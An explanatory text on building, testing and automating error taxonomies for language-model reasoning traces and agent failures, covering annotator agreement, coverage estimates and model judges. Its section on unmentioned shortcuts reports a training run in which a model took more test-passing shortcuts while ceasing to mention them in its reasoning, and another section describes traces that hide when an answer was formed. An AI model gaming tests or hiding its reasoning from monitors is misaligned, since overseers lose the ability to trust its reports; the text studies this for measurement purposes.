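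With more than two annotators, the team can also see whether one person disagrees with the others unusually often. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide unusually complete figures for this in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave two language-model agents half of a puzzle each and studied how much worse the pair did than one model with the whole puzzle. A judge model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. To check the judge, four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations, half of them failures.

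| Question | Fleiss' kappa, four experts | Lowest and highest pair | Judge against expert majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could every claim be traced to what an agent had seen? | 0.398 | 0.306 to 0.494 | 0.707 |
| Did an agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.467 to 0.772 | 0.668 |
| Did they combine both views before deciding? | 0.694 | 0.608 to 0.832 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer? | 0.567 | 0.368 to 0.696 | 0.508 |

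Agreement on the first question is low for every pair of experts, so replacing one of them wouldn't help much. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to find every invented value in a long transcript. The question seems badly suited to a whole conversation, since an expert who misses one invented value gives the opposite answer from one who notices it. Asking about each claim separately would probably work better, though it would take longer.

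The fourth question looks different because the second expert's average kappa with the other three is 0.50, while the first and third experts average about 0.64. The second expert may have used a different standard for what counts as reworking an answer. It would be worth asking the expert, since the figures alone are too imprecise to conclude much from. With 100 conversations, each pairwise kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 in either direction.

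Once the team knows where the disagreements are, someone has to read them. Three causes are common, and they usually look different on the page:

- **The definition.** Both annotators can justify their label from the codebook, and the same clash keeps recurring.
- **The annotator's expertise.** One person lacks a fact or skill that the label depends on, and changes the label once someone supplies it. James notes that novices vary more than experts but become more consistent with feedback and worked examples.
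- **Real ambiguity.** Annotators understand both readings and still differ, or the same person gives a different answer some weeks later.

The last sign isn't conclusive, since a tired or careless annotator will also be inconsistent. Asking annotators for their reasons as well as their labels helps to tell the two causes apart. "I can't tell whether the model forgot the day off or never read it" describes an ambiguity, while "15 x 7 isn't 105" is an arithmetic mistake by the annotator.

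### Choosing a remedy

| What the disagreements look like | What to try |
| --- | --- |
| The codebook supports two labels for the same error | a precedence rule |
| One annotator keeps differing from the others | training, then a new test |
| A category asks for several judgements at once | splitting it |
| Two categories remain hard to separate, and nobody needs the difference | merging them |
| Almost every error gets the same label, or a label is almost never used | dropping the distinction or the label |
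| Informed people still disagree | keeping both labels |

A precedence rule is usually the first thing to try, because it takes little work and keeps all the categories. In the three-category example, the rule might be that "misread" takes precedence whenever the step conflicts with words in the problem. If that turned 15 of the 20 disputes into agreed misreadings, kappa would be about 0.80, nearly the same as after merging, and the developer could still tell the two kinds of error apart.

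Training makes sense when the codebook is clear but some annotators don't yet apply it well. It doesn't fix a vague definition, though it may pass on the trainer's own interpretation by word of mouth. If that happens, the trainer should add the interpretation to the codebook.

Splitting can apply to a broad category or to the labelling decision itself. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* tried the second kind. Two annotators classified how two versions of the same Qwen model, one trained to reason at length and one ordinary, reasoned about short arguments. They labelled 34 traces from each version as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined, and most disputes were between "formal" and "mixed".

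One disputed trace is about whether a duty to recycle a bottle implies a duty to recycle it or burn it at home. It mentions the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but rejects the conclusion because burning plastic is harmful. One annotator labelled this "everyday" and the other "mixed". Both noticed the practical considerations, but they disagreed about whether a passing mention of logic should change the label.

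The annotators had also recorded whether each trace contained explicit logical language, everyday language and uncertainty. The research team derived a new label for each trace from these simpler judgements. Logical cues alone made it formal, everyday cues alone made it everyday, both together made it a conflict, and anything else was undetermined. Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the other. According to the team, annotators saw the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but had trouble combining them, while the other model's traces were unclear to begin with.

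This is plausible, but the sample is too small to settle it. If chance agreement was about 40%, each of these kappas is uncertain by more than 0.25 in either direction. The team also devised the new scheme after seeing the disagreements and tested it on the same traces. The labels describe styles of reasoning, so the result may not hold for labels that describe errors.

The approach is still worth copying. Annotators could answer two yes-or-no questions instead of choosing between "misread" and "invalid inference": does the step conflict with the problem, and does its conclusion follow from what it assumes? A fixed rule would then assign the category based on their answers. Step 2 of the clinic trace conflicts with the problem, but 105 does follow if you assume seven days, so both answers would be yes and the category would be "misread". If annotators disagreed, the team would at least know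 which question they had answered differently.

Merging two categories is reasonable when a precedence rule has failed and both errors have the same remedy. Annotators can keep recording the finer label while the team reports only the broader one, so the two can be separated later. Dropping is more drastic. The Durham physics pilot dropped its error-type field because two categories accounted for most of the labels. Before removing a rare category, it helps to consider how bad its errors are, because a category that appears twice in 500 traces might still be the one that leads a clinic to use expired stock.

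Keeping both labels makes sense in cases like the clinic that "closes for the weekend", where informed readers may disagree about whether Saturday is a working day. One annotator would label the error a misreading of the problem, and another would label it an unsupported assumption. A codebook could require annotators to choose one label, but the resulting agreement would reflect the rule more than the error.

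Whatever the remedy, the team has to test it on new traces, because a rule written to settle 20 particular disputes will settle most of them even if it doesn't help annotators agree on other traces.

### Disagreement as information

James reviews a growing body of work that treats low agreement as data rather than as a fault to repair. On this view, annotators disagree partly because texts are ambiguous and partly because their standards differ, and a single "correct" label hides both causes. Similar experts may agree closely because they share a blind spot. The proposed alternative is to publish the distribution of labels. If three of five annotators call a step an unsupported assumption and two accept it, the dataset records 60% and 40%, and a model can learn from those proportions.

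In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, as well as to accept or reject a set of categories. There is a good case for doing this with reasoning traces. Whether a step needs more justification depends on the reader, as annotators found with trivial statements and redundancy, and a trace that gives career advice has no answer key.

The counterargument is that much disagreement is simply error. If one annotator says that 15 x 6 is 90 and another says 95, checking with a calculator is better than recording each answer at 50%. Artstein and Poesio compare inconsistent annotators to witnesses who contradict each other. Either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the data, and in both cases it is hard to know what happened. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation shows a practical danger, which is that a model can learn one annotator's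 habit as easily as a real pattern.

Both sides could accept a further test, in which a second group of annotators labels the same steps. The второй group should split in roughly the same way on the same steps if the ambiguity is real, but will disagree about different steps if the first split came from slips or inattention. This doubles the labelling, so it is only practical for a sample, but it gives some reason to believe a 60% label. Keeping every annotator's original label alongside the final one takes almost no effort, and it allows later checks that are impossible once a majority vote has replaced the originals.

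### Faults in reported scores

Published agreement scores often don't show whether new annotators could apply the codebook, which is usually what readers want to know. James cites a study of 591 datasets that found many papers report kappas without taking into account imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise. Four faults are especially relevant to error taxonomies.

A team should measure agreement before its annotators discuss their labels. Artstein and Poesio say that labels settled through discussion can't be used to measure whether others could reproduce them. Discussion can raise the score a great deal, as it did for FaithBench, where alpha was as low as 0 beforehand. It is still a good way to settle the final labels once the score has been computed.

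A second mistake is testing the codebook on the traces used to develop it. The definitions already fit those traces, and the annotators may remember what they decided. MAST's kappa, for example, was higher in its final development rounds than on new systems.

Some papers also present agreement between people and a model as if it were agreement between people. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the model judge matched the experts' majority on the first question with a kappa of 0.707, while the experts matched each other at only 0.398. They report both figures and suggest that taking a majority vote removed some of the individual experts' noise. A reader who saw only the 0.707 might conclude that the question was easy to answer consistently. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares a judge with a group and the second compares individuals. A fairer test would compare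 each expert, and then the judge, with the majority of the remaining experts.

A reasonable average can hide a category that doesn't work. The mean kappa for the four questions is 0.577. Sun and colleagues describe agreement as moderate to substantial throughout, but the first question's kappa is 0.398, just below the usual boundary for "moderate". They also find that this question separates failed conversations from successful ones most cleanly, so one of their main results depends on the judgement their experts made least consistently.

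## Finding the errors a taxonomy misses

A taxonomy may miss many errors even when annotators agree closely. Nobody has a complete list of the errors, so a team can't measure coverage directly. It can estimate coverage by counting "other" labels, asking people to describe errors without seeing the categories, tracking how often new traces require new categories, and trying the taxonomy on a different kind of task.

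### Counting "other" labels

The rate of "other" labels is easy to compute, and a high rate clearly indicates gaps in the taxonomy. A low rate is weaker evidence of good coverage, because annotators often put an odd error in the nearest category.

General labels can also hide gaps in a taxonomy. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sort the failures of tool-using agents into 65 types, some of which are general labels for failures whose source is clear but whose mechanism isn't. One of these labels, for failures that originate outside the agent, covers 77 of the 1,196 failures they collected from GitHub and is the third most common type in that set.

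These 77 failures may not need new categories, since annotators used the general label when a bug report gave too little detail. A codebook should therefore have one label for "no category fits" and another for "can't tell which category fits". In the clinic example, "97 a week" belongs under the second label, and adding categories wouldn't help. Annotators should also briefly describe the error whenever they choose "no category fits", because five such errors are more likely to justify a new category if their descriptions match.

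### Describing errors without the categories

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran several coverage checks on a taxonomy of errors in debates where several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer, on tasks such as medical questions, finance, ethics and programming. It has six parent categories (reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence), with 26 narrower labels below them.

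Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. The team then matched these descriptions to the taxonomy's labels. It found a narrow label for 93.4% of the errors and at least a parent category for 98.1%. The remaining 1.9% fit no category.

This is a better test than the rate of "other" because the categories can't influence what annotators notice. Its weak point is the matching of descriptions to categories. If an annotator wrote of the clinic trace, "It never checks whether the answer makes sense," none of the categories discussed so far would fit well, but someone who wanted high coverage could call it a missing step. Broad labels, such as Pitre and colleagues' "unsupported assumption or guessing", make this easier. It would be safer to have two people match the descriptions independently, including at least one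 who didn't help write the taxonomy. The 200 debates also seem to come from the same pool as the ones used to build the categories, so the result doesn't show how well the taxonomy fits new material.

The annotators then labelled the same debates using the taxonomy. Their Jaccard agreement was 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for narrow ones. These figures aren't corrected for chance. Recovery failures occur in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%, so annotators who ticked both every time would overlap a great deal.

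High coverage can also come from categories that say very little. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, collected 601 traces in which a small model got a school mathematics problem wrong. They read thirty of them and drew up six types of error:

- Calculation: the arithmetic is wrong.
- Hallucination: a random number appears.
- Operator: the model multiplies where it should divide, for example.
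- Operand: a number from the problem or the trace appears in the wrong place.
- Added step: the model does an unnecessary calculation.
- Forgotten step: the model leaves out a necessary one.

Two of the researchers then sorted the wrong traces using a shared rubric, and 93.5% fitted at least one type. Thirty traces are enough to find common errors, since a type that occurs in 10% of traces has only a 4% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. But the six types come close to listing every way in which one equation can differ from the right one, so high coverage isn't surprising. In step 2 of the clinic trace, the 7 isn't in the problem, so the closest type is probably "hallucination", but a developer couldn't learn from that label that the model hadn't accounted for the six-day week. The claim about shelf life contains no equation and fits none of the types well. A trace counts as covered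 if any one of its errors fits, so 93.5% may overstate the share of errors that have a category.

### Categories found against traces read

To see how close it is to saturation, a team can plot the number of categories it has found against the number of traces it has read. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples of various sizes from their 3,211 debates and counted how many of the 26 narrow labels appeared in each:

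| Debates sampled | Narrow labels found |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty debates were also enough to find all six parent categories and all 11 of what the paper calls child categories. Finding the child categories is less impressive than it sounds, because the team created them by subdividing only the three most common narrow labels.

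The labels that take longest to appear are very rare. Only five debates had agents who refused to revise their position despite counterarguments, so a random sample of 500 debates would miss this label about 43% of the time. Only one debate showed sycophancy, where an agent defers to others instead of judging a claim for itself.

This kind of curve always reaches 100% because the list of labels came from the same debates. It shows how many traces a team would need to rediscover the known categories, but not how many categories are still unknown. To estimate that number, the team should record each new category when an annotator first needs it, and plot the curve in that order. Even then, a flat curve may only mean that annotators have grown used to the existing list.

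### The Good-Turing estimate

We can estimate what remains unseen by applying a simple formula to the same records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet caught.

chance that the next error is of a new kind = categories seen exactly once / errors coded

If annotators have coded 200 errors and six categories contain only one error each, the chance that the next error is of a new kind is about 6 / 200, or 3%.

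Six of the 200 errors are the only ones in their category, so each would have been a new kind if it had come last. The 201st error should be in much the same position as any of the others, so its chance of being a new kind is about 6 in 200.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of whether to continue. Another 100 errors should produce about three new categories at most, since each discovery leaves fewer to find. But six is a small number, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

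The formula assumes that errors are independent draws from the same source. Errors from the same trace often aren't independent, so coding one error per trace or counting traces instead is safer. If the model or task changes, the errors no longer come from the same source and the assumption fails.

The team also has to count the rare categories before discarding them or grouping them under "other". If annotators start with 14 tags used only once, the estimate is 7%. Merging synonyms might leave six such tags and properly reduce the estimate to 3%. If the team then moves those six into "other", the formula gives 0%, although the errors haven't changed. Pitre and colleagues instructed the model that consolidated their categories not to keep "tiny one-off labels", so applying the formula to their final list would give an estimate that is far too low. The team can discard one-off labels to shorten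 the codebook, but it should keep the original tags for this calculation.

Even a correct estimate of the chance of a new kind of error doesn't show how harmful that error would be. A 3% chance might be acceptable for formatting mistakes but not for wrong advice about expired stock.

### Moving to a new domain

A taxonomy can look complete until someone applies it to failures from another source. Li and colleagues wrote a first codebook from 397 failures described in research papers, then applied it to the 1,196 failures from GitHub and set aside those that didn't fit. When several of these had the same mechanism, they added a type and went back over the earlier records.

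The two sources contained very different failures. Badly formatted input accounts for 65 of the GitHub failures and none of those in papers. Failures of external tools and APIs make up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in papers. This may partly reflect what people report, since a developer can easily see that an API is down but not that an agent planned badly. Either way, a team that used only one source would have had a poor picture of the failures in the other.

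Agreement between annotators was low in the pilot, with a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. The team revised the codebook, and a second annotator then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across four questions (who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of work and the capability involved). For the type of failure, it was 0.65 on GitHub and 0.72 on papers, which is respectable for a list of 65 types.

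Li and colleagues also tested MAST's coverage on 50 randomly chosen failures from their material and judged that MAST had no suitable category for 39 of them. This mostly reflects a difference in scope. MAST was built from traces of agents working together, so it wouldn't be expected to cover failures such as a broken API, and it makes finer distinctions about coordination than the newer taxonomy.

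The figure of 39 is also less certain than it looks. The team had separately matched its 65 types to MAST's modes, and under that matching only 33 of the same 50 failures had no counterpart. The two judgements agreed on 36 of the 50 failures (a kappa of about 0.32). Whether a category "covers" an error is evidently hard to judge consistently, so a team that reports coverage should also measure agreement on that judgement.

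Finally, the team froze its taxonomy and applied it to 69 failures from 12 newer papers. The taxonomy covered 68 of them, all but "context collapse", which may need its own type. This is a good result, but with 69 failures the true share of misses could be as high as 8%, and new research papers are not a very different domain from old ones.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, changed a more basic assumption. In most earlier studies, the agents work for the same person or organisation. Here each agent represents a different one, keeps its own documents and tools private, and can reach the others only by message. Their interests may coincide or conflict, as between a buyer and a seller. From more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, the team derived 20 failure modes in four groups:

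- Discovery and delegation: an agent doesn't find out what another can do, or doesn't ask it.
- Grounding and consistency: an agent acts on a wrong picture of what the other side has, or their records conflict.
- Verification: an agent relies on a claim without checking it.
- Conduct and fidelity: an agent breaks the limits set by the party it represents or the rules of the exchange.

In one legal task, the lead agent wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead agent had never asked for it. Someone who read only the lead agent's trace would find nothing wrong, because the report was missing from its files. To label this error, annotators need a log of what every agent held. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that, without such logs, an observer can't tell this mistake from a deliberate lie. If the logs are incomplete, a true statement can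 look like a fabrication.

Some of the 20 modes appear only in larger groups of agents. In larger teams, lead agents more often submitted their work before the others had replied, and buyers can collude only if there are several of them. Researchers who studied only pairs of agents could stop finding new modes without ever seeing these failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their list as "not exhaustive", even though it had stabilised on their data.

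### Checking successful traces

A taxonomy built from failures can also be tested on successful traces. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that ended in a correct answer and had a language model list the errors in each without knowing the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them, and only 0.6% of the errors had no label. The table compares these debates with failed ones on the same six datasets.

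| Category | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. The comparison is flawed, as they partly acknowledge, because the instructions for labelling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates didn't mention the outcome. They think this is the main reason communication errors look more common in the successful debates, and they interpret only the large differences between the two sets.

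Even the large gaps may be misleading. In a separate experiment, the team had a model label 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. The debates were paired, with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Premature consensus, where agents agree before checking the answer, appeared in 134 debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong ones. In the main comparison, it appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. That gap could come from the labelling instructions or from easier questions in the successful group. The definition of one recovery label also mentions the correct final answer, so a successful debate could hardly receive that label. Teams comparing the two groups should label both under the same instructions, with the outcomes hidden.

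### Omitted steps

A partial remedy is to list, before reading the trace, what a sound answer has to use. For the clinic, the list would be 12 boxes, 40 vials per box, 15 vials a day, six days a week and a whole number of weeks. Annotators then tick each item as it appears in the trace. The six-day week would remain unticked, which points to the mistake in step 2. The list reveals only the omission of items its author thought to include, so someone who forgot about expiry dates wouldn't notice that a trace had ignored them.

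A correct solution can skip steps, so a missing line isn't always an error. When Misra and colleagues inserted mistakes into 7,473 correct solutions, they had to drop 560 because those solutions skipped or implied steps, which kept a program from carrying the mistake forward. Annotators should mark an omission as an error only if they can say what result it changed or what risk it left unchecked.

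### Answers settled before the written reasoning

A trace may also contain every step and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If the clinic model had settled on 4 weeks before writing anything, the text could be identical, and annotators would still label step 2 as the source of the mistake.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* looks for such cases in nine open models. After each step, it estimates from the model's internal activations how much probability the model already gives to the correct answer, and counts anything above 30% as commitment. It then checks whether that answer has appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The mismatches fall into five categories:

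| Category | What the detector looks for | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulated steps | the text continues, but the internal estimate barely moves | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | the estimate jumps, with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | the estimate and the text clearly disagree | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | a run of disagreement ends without explanation | 5.2% |
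| Premature convergence | the estimate settles at least two steps before the text gives the answer | 1.4% |

These categories overlap heavily. In one large sample, 68.4% of the mismatched steps met more than one definition.

Three language models that saw only the text agreed with each other slightly more than the human annotators had (an AC1 of 0.78 against 0.71). However, they put 82% of the cases under premature convergence, whereas the detector mostly found confabulated steps. The two categories sound alike, which may partly explain the difference, although 85% of the detector's confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence. Judges can therefore agree on a category even when the text doesn't contain enough information to assign it.

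Some evidence suggests that the confabulated steps contribute little to the answer. Cutting a trace off at one of them left the model's accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. But the detector tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong one, like the 4 weeks in the clinic example, would count as uncommitted. The study therefore shows that a trace can hide when an answer was formed, but not how many errors are hidden this way. In an error taxonomy, early commitment belongs in a separate field that annotators fill in only if they have evidence from outside the text.

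### Shortcuts left unmentioned

Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Annotators can easily apply a category for this when the model states in its trace that it is taking a shortcut. In October 2026, Google published an example of what happens when training discourages models from stating this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to the safety of its new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

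In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

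The table shows how this could change a category count, assuming that there were 100 shortcuts at first and that their number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Annotators who read only the traces would report about 10% fewer shortcuts when there were actually 26% more. A keyword search would mislead even more, because the keywords appeared 61% less often. Neither a better definition nor higher agreement between annotators would fix this, because the annotators would be labelling the text correctly.

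The team needs to look for shortcuts in the model's output, for example by running its code on new tests, and record separately whether the trace mentions them. Doing this for a sample also lets the team correct the larger count. At the end of this run, the model mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, so dividing the 80 visible ones by 0.636 recovers the full 126. The team has to repeat the correction after each round of training, since using the 11.2% omission rate from the start would give only about 90.

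## Using language models to build and apply a taxonomy

Labelling traces by hand is slow and expensive. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $12.66 per agent trace, and each trace took 30 to 40 minutes to label. At that rate, labelling 10,000 traces would cost about $127,000 and take at least 5,000 hours. Many teams therefore give some of the work to language models.

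A language model can propose the categories or assign existing categories to errors. People can review and correct a proposed list before using it. Mistakes in assigning categories are harder to notice because the total for each category doesn't show which errors were mislabeled.

### Proposing categories from thousands of failures

ErrorMap is a method that automates roughly what human coders do when they describe errors freely and then group the descriptions. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, give the procedure:

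1. An analyst model receives a question, a wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error.
2. A model reads a batch of these labels and proposes categories. It revises them as it reads further batches, then reviews the whole list.
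3. A model assigns each error to a category, based on its label. Steps 2 and 3 can then run again inside each category to produce subcategories.

In one example, the problem is to find all positive integers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. The solution is 10, 10 and 1 in any order, but the final answer included only one of the three orders. The analyst model listed six requirements, found that the search had also stopped too early, and wrote the label "Incomplete solution set". The label covers both faults, although only the missing orders made the answer wrong.

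Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories. The most common are logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors.

Most of the evidence that the list works comes from another model. A judge model chose between each assigned category and an alternative drawn at random from the list, and it preferred the assigned category 92% of the time. But guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is usually easy to reject. If an error could plausibly belong to two categories, the alternative would be the other plausible one only about one time in 16.

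The labels were less stable than the categories. When the team reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels described different errors in 25 pairs. In the rest, they overlapped or differed only in how specific they were. Rerunning the grouping stage with a reworded prompt and a larger sample recovered 88% of the original categories. Rerunning it with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered 52%, mostly the common ones.

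Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared ErrorMap's results on one benchmark with an earlier manual analysis and found a similar distribution of errors. This is encouraging, but two labellers can produce the same distribution while disagreeing about many individual errors. They also call using models to analyse models' mistakes "somewhat circular".

They saw no overlaps among the 17 categories, but the clinic trace suggests some. The model's failure to use the six-day week could be a "specification misinterpretation", which has a subcategory for misinterpreted constraints, or a "missing required element", which in practice includes ignored constraints. It could even be a "counting error", which has a subcategory for omitted constraints. A team that borrowed this list would still need precedence rules.

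### Proposing categories for one system

A general list can't anticipate every failure of a particular agent system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of MAST's creators, presents AdaMAST, a method that generates a new taxonomy for each system from its own traces. AdaMAST fixes only three groups in advance, according to where a developer would intervene: the system as a whole, an agent's role, or knowledge of the domain.

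A model first works out the domain and the agents' roles from a sample of traces. It then proposes categories for each group, removes duplicates, and checks for overlaps and gaps. Across 203 runs, the median number of categories fell from 24 to 20 during this process.

The draft then has to pass an agreement test. Four model annotators label five traces that the generator hasn't seen. They look for errors independently and keep those that at least two of them found. They then sort these errors into the three groups and assign categories, with up to two rounds of discussion. The taxonomy passes if the annotators' mean pairwise kappa is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and repeats the test on new traces, for up to five rounds.

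This is a useful way to find badly drawn boundaries, but it is a lenient test. Kappa measures agreement on broad failure areas, so annotators can pass while disagreeing about the categories inside them. They also discuss cases and develop shared decision rules, which researchers testing a codebook with human annotators would try to avoid. And with only five traces, a poor taxonomy could pass by chance. If it had a 20% chance of passing each round, and the edits didn't improve it, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds.

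AdaMAST's categories are specific to each system. The lists for six domains shared only 14% of their categories on average. A developer fixing one agent may want such specific categories, but they rule out most comparisons between systems. A fixed list such as ErrorAtlas is better for those comparisons.

The practical advantage over a fixed list may also be small. A coding agent solved 35 of 50 tasks when it used AdaMAST's categories to check its own work, compared with 34 using MAST's 14 categories, 30 using free-form reflection and 25 with no added check.

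### Why models agree with each other

Language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output, so they may choose the same plausible label for the same bad reason. Kappa can't correct for a shared mistake. If four models all label the wrong number in step 2 of the clinic trace a calculation error, their agreement is perfect even though the label is wrong.

Cemri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They had four models label 117 of the *TRAIL* traces, which human experts had already labelled, and translated the results into *TRAIL*'s 20 categories. After one round of discussion, the agreement was:

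| Comparison | Kappa, broad areas | Kappa, 20 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model with another | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| One model with the experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with the experts nearly as well as with each other on the broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors), but on the 20 categories they agreed with each other about twice as well as with the experts. Some of this gap may come from the discussion, which tends to make the models agree, and some from translating between two sets of categories. Still, a team that saw only the agreement between models would badly overestimate how well the models' detailed labels matched people's.

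Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. Before any discussion, a mixed panel matched the experts better than four copies of GPT-5.4 when one vote was enough to assign a label (0.68 against 0.63). When a label needed three votes, the four copies did much better (0.56 against 0.31), probably because the mixed panel rarely reached three votes.

Agreement among human annotators shows whether other people can apply the codebook, which agreement among models can't show. Neither kind of agreement proves that the labels are correct, because people share blind spots, as models do.

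### How well models assign categories

MAST also comes with an automatic labeller that uses a language model. Its kappa against human labels was 0.58 when the prompt contained only the definitions and 0.77 when it also included examples. With examples, the labeller found 77% of the failures that people had marked. Examples probably help because they show the boundaries of each category, as near misses do in a codebook for human annotators.

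*TRAIL* sets a harder task, in which a labeller must categorise each error and locate it. The dataset contains 841 errors in 148 traces of agents doing web research or fixing software. In 2025, the best model reached a joint accuracy (the right category in the right place) of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces.

Newer models do better, especially with a better procedure. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks, describes a system that judges each model call and tool call separately, then assesses the whole trace. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) must cite a place in the trace for every claim. A separate checker then looks up each cited place.

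| Labeller | Research traces | Software traces | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 0.15 | 0.01 | share of reported errors that match an annotation |
| GPT-5.4, call by call | 0.62 | 0.64 | the same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once | 0.22 | 0.04 | share of annotated errors found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with evidence checks | 0.44 | 0.10 | the same |

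The first two rows aren't comparable with the last two, because the papers define joint accuracy in opposite ways. A labeller that correctly reports one of a trace's five errors and nothing else scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second. Both papers show that the same model labels much better when it doesn't have to judge a long trace in one pass. But even the evidence-checking system missed more than half of the annotated errors in research traces and 90% of those in software traces.

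Scores also vary widely between categories. Nearly all the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored 0 at detecting context handling failures, where an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions, but all of them detected some invented statements. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the errors, so they strongly affect any average. Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern when models labelled whole debates directly. The models sometimes identified broad categories but did poorly on narrow ones, particularly when deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

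Models are better at labeling what a passage does than what is wrong with it. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026), models divided coding traces into eight kinds of action, such as designing a solution, writing code and checking the result. Agreement with two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.816. An annotator can recognize a check without knowing whether it is sound, so this figure is weak evidence of how well models label errors.

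For the harder question of whether a trace was valid, Yin and colleagues asked three models three times each and sent the case to people if the winning label had 80% or less of the confidence-weighted vote. This saves a lot of human work, but it catches only mistakes on which the models disagree. A team that copies the method should also have people check a random sample of the cases that were not sent to them.

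### Different causes for the same failure

Models can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about why. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and failure categories. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded, but the failure types they assigned varied a great deal. In one case, a system apologised and said its tools couldn't find the country of a particular politician. One judge labelled this an "empty prediction" and another labelled it a "wrong fact/entity".

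Neither label fits well, because the response wasn't empty and didn't name a wrong country. The obvious fix is to add a category for refusals. Disagreement between models can therefore help a team find gaps in a taxonomy, even though agreement is weak evidence that the taxonomy works.

Other disagreements come from missing information. Ma and colleagues describe a system that kept producing the right answer but never finished, because it was stuck in a review loop. A judge that sees only the responses may call this a success. To label such failures, it needs the log showing that the run didn't end.

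Model judges may also apply a rule more literally than people do. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* compares its system's judgements with human ones on 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant tasks. Of the 65 disagreements, 48 arose because the system applied a criterion more strictly, and all but three of the 65 were about what the criterion meant rather than the facts. A clearer codebook might fix this, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily do so.

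### Checking a model against people

Before relying on a model's labels, a team needs a sample of traces that nobody used to write the codebook or the prompt. At least three people should label the sample independently and without seeing the model's labels. The model should get the same information as the people, with a reference answer only if they had one, because a supplied answer can strongly influence model judges.

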